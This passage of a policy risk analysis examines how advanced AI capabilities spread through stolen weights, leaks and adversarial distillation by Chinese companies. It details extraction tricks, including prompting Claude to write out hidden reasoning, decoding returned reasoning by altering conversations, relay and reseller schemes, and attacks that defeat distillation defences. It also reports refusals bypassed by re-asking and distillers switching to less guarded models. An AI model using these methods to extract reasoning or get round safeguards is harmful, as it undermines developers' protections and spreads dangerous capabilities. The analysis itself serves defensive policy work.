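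States arm their proxies. For example, UN experts have traced missile parts used by the Houthis to Iran. With a model, a sponsor could offer access over a network and keep the weights to itself. Hackers linked to a Chinese company did something similar with stolen emails, running a website where others could read them, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Says China-Linked Hackers Ran Portal Giving Third Parties Access to Stolen* (2026). The sponsor could monitor users and cut them off, which makes the weights less likely to leak, but the model would still count as exposed to those users.

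### How weights differ from exploits

Model weights are far larger than exploits. A two-terabyte model is nearly eight million times the size of one module in the criminals' version of Coruna, which took up about 250 kilobytes. But a model still fits on a few storage drives, so its size would hardly hinder a state that chose to pass on its copy, or an official who could get near the machines.

Running costs exclude more people. An attacker can deliver an exploit from an ordinary web server, but a large model needs specialised chips with enough memory to hold it. A lone actor might not be able to afford the chips, or might worry that a cloud company would notice what he was running. This protection fails if one well-funded gang hosts the model and sells access to it. Brokers already sell access to Claude using stolen keys.

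A state can use a model without handing it to anyone, and this is probably the difference that most lowers the chance of spread. An attacker who uses an exploit has to send it to the target. Google's researchers collected a few hundred samples of Coruna this way, and in one attack the criminals had carelessly left all the code readable. A state can use a model to plan attacks for years while its victims see only the results. The state's own hackers don't need the model's files either, because they can work through a terminal that gives them only answers.

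A state that holds a stolen model has a strong reason to keep it secret, because it loses its advantage if its rivals get the model too. The owner of an exploit has the same reason, but would also lose the use of the exploit if it spread, because somebody would eventually find it and fix the flaw. A stolen model would keep working however many others had copies. A corrupt official who sold a copy of the model would therefore do less obvious damage, and his superiors might take longer to notice.

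If somebody openly offered a stolen model for sale, the developer might recognise it from its answers or from a hidden mark in the weights. That could expose the original theft, so a state has good reason not to let its copy circulate. But the developer would learn little from a mark if the new owner ran the model privately and showed its answers to nobody, so tracing deters open sales more than it deters secret gifts.

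Leaked model weights are much harder to deal with than a leaked exploit. Nobody can recall either, but a software update makes every copy of an exploit less useful, including copies that nobody has found. This happens slowly, as the number of vulnerable machines falls. MoldyRoost was still using Coruna almost three years after Apple released the update that blocks it, and Kulkarni and colleagues were still treating EternalBlue as a prominent threat in 2018. No update can make a leaked model worse at biology, but if the model is good at hacking, defenders can at least use their own copy to find and fix flaws before the stolen one spreads.

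A dishonest insider would also have a wider range of buyers for a stolen model than for an exploit. An exploit for old iPhones is useful to thieves and spies but not to a terrorist group planning an epidemic, while the same model could interest all of them.

Together, these differences probably make a stolen model less likely to leak than an exploit in regular use, at least while the model is new. They also make each leak more harmful. An assessor who applied the record of exploits to models without adjustment would therefore tend to overestimate the chance of a leak and underestimate the damage.

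### How often such secrets escape

The record still allows a rough check on the one in ten chance in the weapons example. Besides the NSA's loss, the CIA lost details of its hacking tools to an employee, and WikiLeaks began publishing them in March 2017 while holding back most of the working code. If both agencies have kept large collections of such tools since about 2000, their combined total is roughly 50 years. Two major losses in that time give a rate of 4 per cent a year for each agency. Counting only the NSA's loss, which put working tools in criminals' hands, gives 2 per cent.

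If a stolen model stays better than anything freely available for three years, the chance that it leaks within that time is between 6 and 12 per cent at those rates (1 − 0.98³ and 1 − 0.96³), so one in ten was a reasonable guess. Two cases can't support a much more precise estimate. The count omits leaks that never became public and losses by contractors such as Trenchant, both of which would raise the rate. On the other hand, a state could guard one model far more closely than a collection of tools that hundreds of officers use every day.

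American agencies may also be a poor guide to Russian or Chinese ones, but Chinese secrets do leak. In 2024 somebody published internal files from i-Soon, a company that hacks for Chinese government agencies.

How long the model stays ahead matters as much as the leak rate. If freely available models caught up after one year instead of three, the chance of a leak that mattered would fall to between 2 and 4 per cent. In the weapons example, leaked copies would then add roughly as many attacks as the small groups' own thefts.

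## Distillation and open-weight release: from Chinese companies to everyone

Freely available models have been catching up with closed ones in well under a year, and Chinese companies publish many of the best. American companies and agencies accuse several of these companies of training their models partly on the answers of closed American models. If the accusation is right, a closed model's abilities can reach criminals through freely available models, without anyone stealing or leaking its weights.

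### Copying a model from its answers

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller versions that cost less to run. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls distillation authorised if it happens within one company or under a permissive licence, and distinguishes this from "adversarial" distillation.

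To copy a rival's model, a company first collects a large set of tasks, such as programming problems. It sends them to the rival's model through ordinary accounts, saves the answers and discards the bad ones. It then trains its own model to predict the remaining answers piece by piece. After that, it usually trains the model further with reinforcement learning, letting it attempt tasks by itself and rewarding success.

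The copier most wants the teacher model's reasoning, the steps it writes out before answering, because a final answer alone doesn't show the student model how to reach it. This is why developers hide the full reasoning of most closed models.

The student can't learn directly from material that the teacher's filters block or that nobody asks about, whereas a thief with the weights gets everything. But the student can also pick up general reasoning, which helps with almost any task. Anthropic found in its own experiments that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the copied exchanges contain little about either subject. The teacher's safeguards don't transfer to the student. In the formula for extra attacks, a successful distiller's exposure is therefore close to 1, but the distilled model provides only part of the original's gain.

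### The advisory of 8 September 2026

The NSA, CISA and FBI formally accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) of distillation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). According to the agencies, these companies have extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

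The companies allegedly reached the models through the developers' own interfaces, cloud providers and resellers that hide the user's identity. They also used "transfer stations", grey-market services that get around American companies' regional restrictions, and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share. When a developer blocked one route, software switched to another.

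The agencies judged that all this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than that the government ordered it. The difference matters little for exposure, because the Chinese state, like anyone else, can download whatever these companies publish.

Some details of the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. Later versions of V3 could have been trained on their outputs, but the original R1 could not. The advisory's list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away. These slips don't undermine the main accusation, but they are a reason for caution about which data went into which model.

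China replied the next day. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning urged the United States to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed China's progress to self-reliance (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies use too, accused Washington of a double standard, and threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

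The commerce ministry's double-standard argument about American companies has some merit. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* quotes court testimony in which Elon Musk, asked whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, answered "Partly." But the argument doesn't excuse fake accounts and stolen access keys, which Interconnects considers a bigger problem than distillation.

### What Anthropic counted

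In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. By September, it had attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese companies and published counts for five of them.

| Company | Period counted in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
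| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The periods differ, so the daily averages are easier to compare than the totals. Not every exchange supplied training data. Zhipu, for instance, used Claude mostly to clean up reasoning it had already collected.

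The companies got at the hidden reasoning in several ways. Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its working before the answer. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the coded reference to its reasoning that Claude returns with each response, then opened a new session and got Claude to turn the reference back into readable text. The other two of the seven companies relied partly on middlemen. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, while MiniMax ran its own reselling service through a shell company, apparently to collect its customers' exchanges.

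Moonshot also relayed its own customers' requests to Claude, almost 300,000 of them in ten days, and presented the answers as the work of its Kimi model. One customer, whom Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese army, uploaded surveillance data about a single person and asked whether the person was behaving abnormally. DeepSeek relayed requests from someone handling data for a Russian defence agency. These users had access to Claude without trying to get it or knowing they had it.

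Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, neither of which the public can use. But NSA, CISA and FBI say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Fable 5, which reportedly shares Mythos 5's weights. Fable's stricter filters deterred one company, Zhipu, which tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, then gave up and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because it judged their safeguards weaker.

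### From the copy to the public

A state that stole a model would want to keep its copy secret, but companies such as Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu publish weights to win users. Once they have trained a student model, it will almost certainly spread to everyone.

The clearest example is Zhipu's GLM-5.3. Anthropic says that before Zhipu published the model, its researchers turned public records of software flaws into hacking exercises, had the other American company's model solve them, and used Opus 4.6 to grade the solutions. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reports that GLM-5.3 could write working attacks on the Firefox browser from security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users. An attack cost roughly $1,000, the entire budget of RAND's weakest attacker.

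There is good evidence that Zhipu collected hacking solutions from an American model and that its next model, GLM-5.3, was good at hacking. Nobody outside Zhipu can say how much the copied solutions contributed to that ability, because finding out would require training GLM-5.3 again without them. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) compares reasoning recovered from closed models with that of open ones, but states that the comparison can't establish that distillation caused any similarity.

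The companies also do their own research. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, natolambert argues that distillation matters most when a developer first teaches a model to reason, and much less in reinforcement learning. Copied answers are a small part of the training data. If we assume Alibaba's 151 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would total about 300 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion, about fifty times as many. However, a small amount of good reasoning can improve a model far more than its share of the text would suggest.

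Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Given that gap, one would expect the two Chinese companies to be further behind than they are. Distillation could be part of the reason they aren't, but so could skilled engineers and the fact that catching up usually costs less than leading. Distillation has probably shortened the lag by an unknown number of months, and good open models would probably exist without it.

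### How far behind the free models are

Several organisations have measured how far open models lag behind closed ones by comparing each open model's release date with that of the closed model it matches. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) used 70 short hacking tasks and a set of simulated networks, one of which has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, assessed the same leading open model, GLM-5.2, and Epoch AI has measured the lag in both overall ability and hacking.

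| Test | Open models | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Overall ability (Epoch AI) | Best open models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Overall ability (CAISI) | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Attacks on simulated networks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Hacking (Epoch AI) | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap later narrowed. Epoch AI's October figure for GLM-5.3 suggests that the narrowing may not have continued. AISI's simulated networks also had no active defenders, and the test can't show whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long task.

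Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made unusually large gains in hacking in April 2026, and AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will match those gains. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. So open models, which trail ordinary releases by a few months, could trail the models that companies most want to withhold by longer.

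On weapons-related tasks, the gap between Kimi K3 and Anthropic's models depended on the task. Anthropic had models write software to steer a simulated drone into a parked car. Opus 5's drone hit the car on 80 per cent of launches, compared with 15 per cent for Kimi K3's. Across all nine versions of the task, including those with moving and camouflaged vehicles, the hit rates were 20 per cent for Opus 5 and 1.6 per cent for Kimi K3. The gap was much smaller when models had to work out where anonymous social media users lived from a week of posts. Kimi K3's typical error was 26 kilometres, compared with 20 kilometres for the best Claude model.

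In biology, Zhang cites a test from August 2025 in which OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below a leading closed OpenAI model on practical laboratory knowledge. That is one old test, and it doesn't show how many months open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Open-weight models also have weaker protection. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models CAISI compared it with.

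### What it takes to run one

The strongest open models are too large for a home computer. A model with a trillion parameters, the size of Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2, takes up about 500 gigabytes even when each parameter is compressed to half a byte. A top gaming card has 32 gigabytes of memory. Eight data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each would hold the model, and cloud companies rent them by the hour. At an assumed $3 per chip, the server would cost $24 an hour. RAND's amateur attacker, with a budget of $1,000, could run it for about 42 hours, and its lone professional, with $10,000, for about 17 days.

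Most users don't need their own server, because many companies host open models and charge for each answer. AISI estimated that one long attempt on a simulated network, using 100 million tokens, cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. DeepSeek's model sometimes refused a task, but AISI got past this by asking again.

Smaller models take longer to catch up. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best closed models within a year. Recently, a criminal with a few thousand dollars has had to wait about four to seven months after a closed model's release for a comparable open model, while someone who wants to work unobserved on a home computer has had to wait up to a year.

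Free models help defenders as well. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic, Papadatos, who thinks this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. His objection is strongest for organisations without security staff, which gain little from a tool nobody there has time to use.

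### What a short lead does to the risk from theft

In the weapons example, theft added about 0.0099 attacks a year once the estimate included a one in ten chance of a leak. If the stolen model stayed ahead of every freely available model for three years, the total would be about 0.03 attacks.

If the lead lasts six months, the theft can matter only during that time, and a leak is less likely to happen within it. At the rate suggested by the NSA's and CIA's losses, the chance of a leak in those six months is between 1 and 2 per cent. At 1.5 per cent, the theft adds about 0.0016 attacks in total, roughly an eighteenth as many as before.

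However, the overall danger is not lower. Once an equally capable free model appears, every small group's exposure rises to 1, which in the same example adds 0.1 attacks a year. Over the remaining two and a half years, that is 0.25 attacks, about 150 times as many as the theft adds. If distillation brought the free model forward by just three months (an invented figure), those months alone would add 0.025 attacks, about fifteen times as many as the theft.

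This calculation assumes that the free model would help with a biological weapon as much as the stolen one. This assumption is the weakest part, because the measured lags come from general and hacking tests. If the free model gave only half the gain, it would add 0.05 attacks a year instead of 0.1, and the stolen original would keep half its value after the six months.

A six-month lead is worth much more to a state that hacks every day. In the cyber example, states with a stolen model added 0.8 successful attacks a year, so they would add 0.4 in the six months before the free model arrived. In that time, a state could also copy data that stays valuable for decades. The short lag therefore reduces the extra risk from criminals who might receive a leaked copy more than it reduces the extra risk from the state that stole the model.

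An assessor should also check the date from which the lag is measured. The measured lags start at a closed model's release, but a thief could take the weights while the developer was still testing the model, which would lengthen the thief's lead. The estimate also depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish their best models. If they stopped, criminals would have to wait longer for comparable models, and each theft would matter more.

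### How well the defences work

Developers have tried to make copying slower and the copied material less useful. Anthropic looks for groups of accounts that behave like a reselling network, blocks requests that resemble extraction, and can require users to prove their identity. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, describes a similar combination of model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement.

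According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), early evidence suggests that its new methods have cut the data that distillers collect by around 90 to 99 per cent. Cuts of that size would reduce Alibaba's 151 million exchanges to between 1.5 million and 15 million. The higher figure is nearly as many as Anthropic attributed to all three companies in February. Anthropic has also found that distillation can bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. Later defences also cannot take back the transcripts that the companies already have.

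Another defence is to show users only a summary of the model's reasoning. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) confirms that training a student directly on answers and summaries doesn't work very well. But students improved substantially when trained on plausible reasoning that a model had invented to fit each answer, without access to the original reasoning.

*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. The attacker expands the visible output into an approximation of the hidden reasoning, trains a student model on it and then applies reinforcement learning. The idea is that the student needs only a rough start, because it can learn the rest through its own practice. The paper mainly compares results on hard mathematics problems, whose answers a computer can check.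 Reinforcement learning would be harder in biology, where checking an answer may require a laboratory.

Defences against distillation also protect some subjects better than others. *DistillGuard* (2026) tested three kinds of defence. Rewording the teacher's answers protected nothing. Poisoning them with bad examples mainly hurt the student's conversational ability, and restricting what the teacher reveals mainly hurt the student's mathematics. No defence did much to reduce the student's programming ability, perhaps because finished code already shows how to solve the problem. This makes it harder to keep hacking skills from criminals, since writing exploits is largely programming.

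In August 2026 Anthropic began blocking the trick that Moonshot and DeepSeek had used. Claude's reasoning reaches customers in encrypted form, and they send it back with each new message so that Claude can continue. A user could get Claude to print the reasoning in readable form by changing the earlier conversation. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the system now rejects reasoning that comes back with an altered conversation. The check covers every account on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but on several other recent models it covers only accounts created since 31 August. Some of the newer models also refuse to read reasoning produced by an unconnected account, so a banned distiller can't simply move its collection to a new account.

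This also causes problems for honest developers. Many programs shorten or rewrite earlier messages to save space. These programs now produce errors unless the developer changes them or lets Claude continue without its earlier reasoning, which can make Claude write significantly more.

NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive, but say the Chinese companies already check the quality of what they collect to detect such countermeasures. Secret changes can also make customers lose trust in a developer. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it announced that it would quietly make the model less helpful to some people developing frontier AI. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi reports that the company reversed the policy within 48 hours after a fierce reaction.

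Even a very good defence protects only the company that uses it. Zhipu moved to less protected models when Fable's safeguards hindered it, much as a state could steal from the least secure of three similar companies. The agencies therefore also want model developers, cloud providers and resellers to compare what they see, since a campaign spread across all of them may look like ordinary use to each one.
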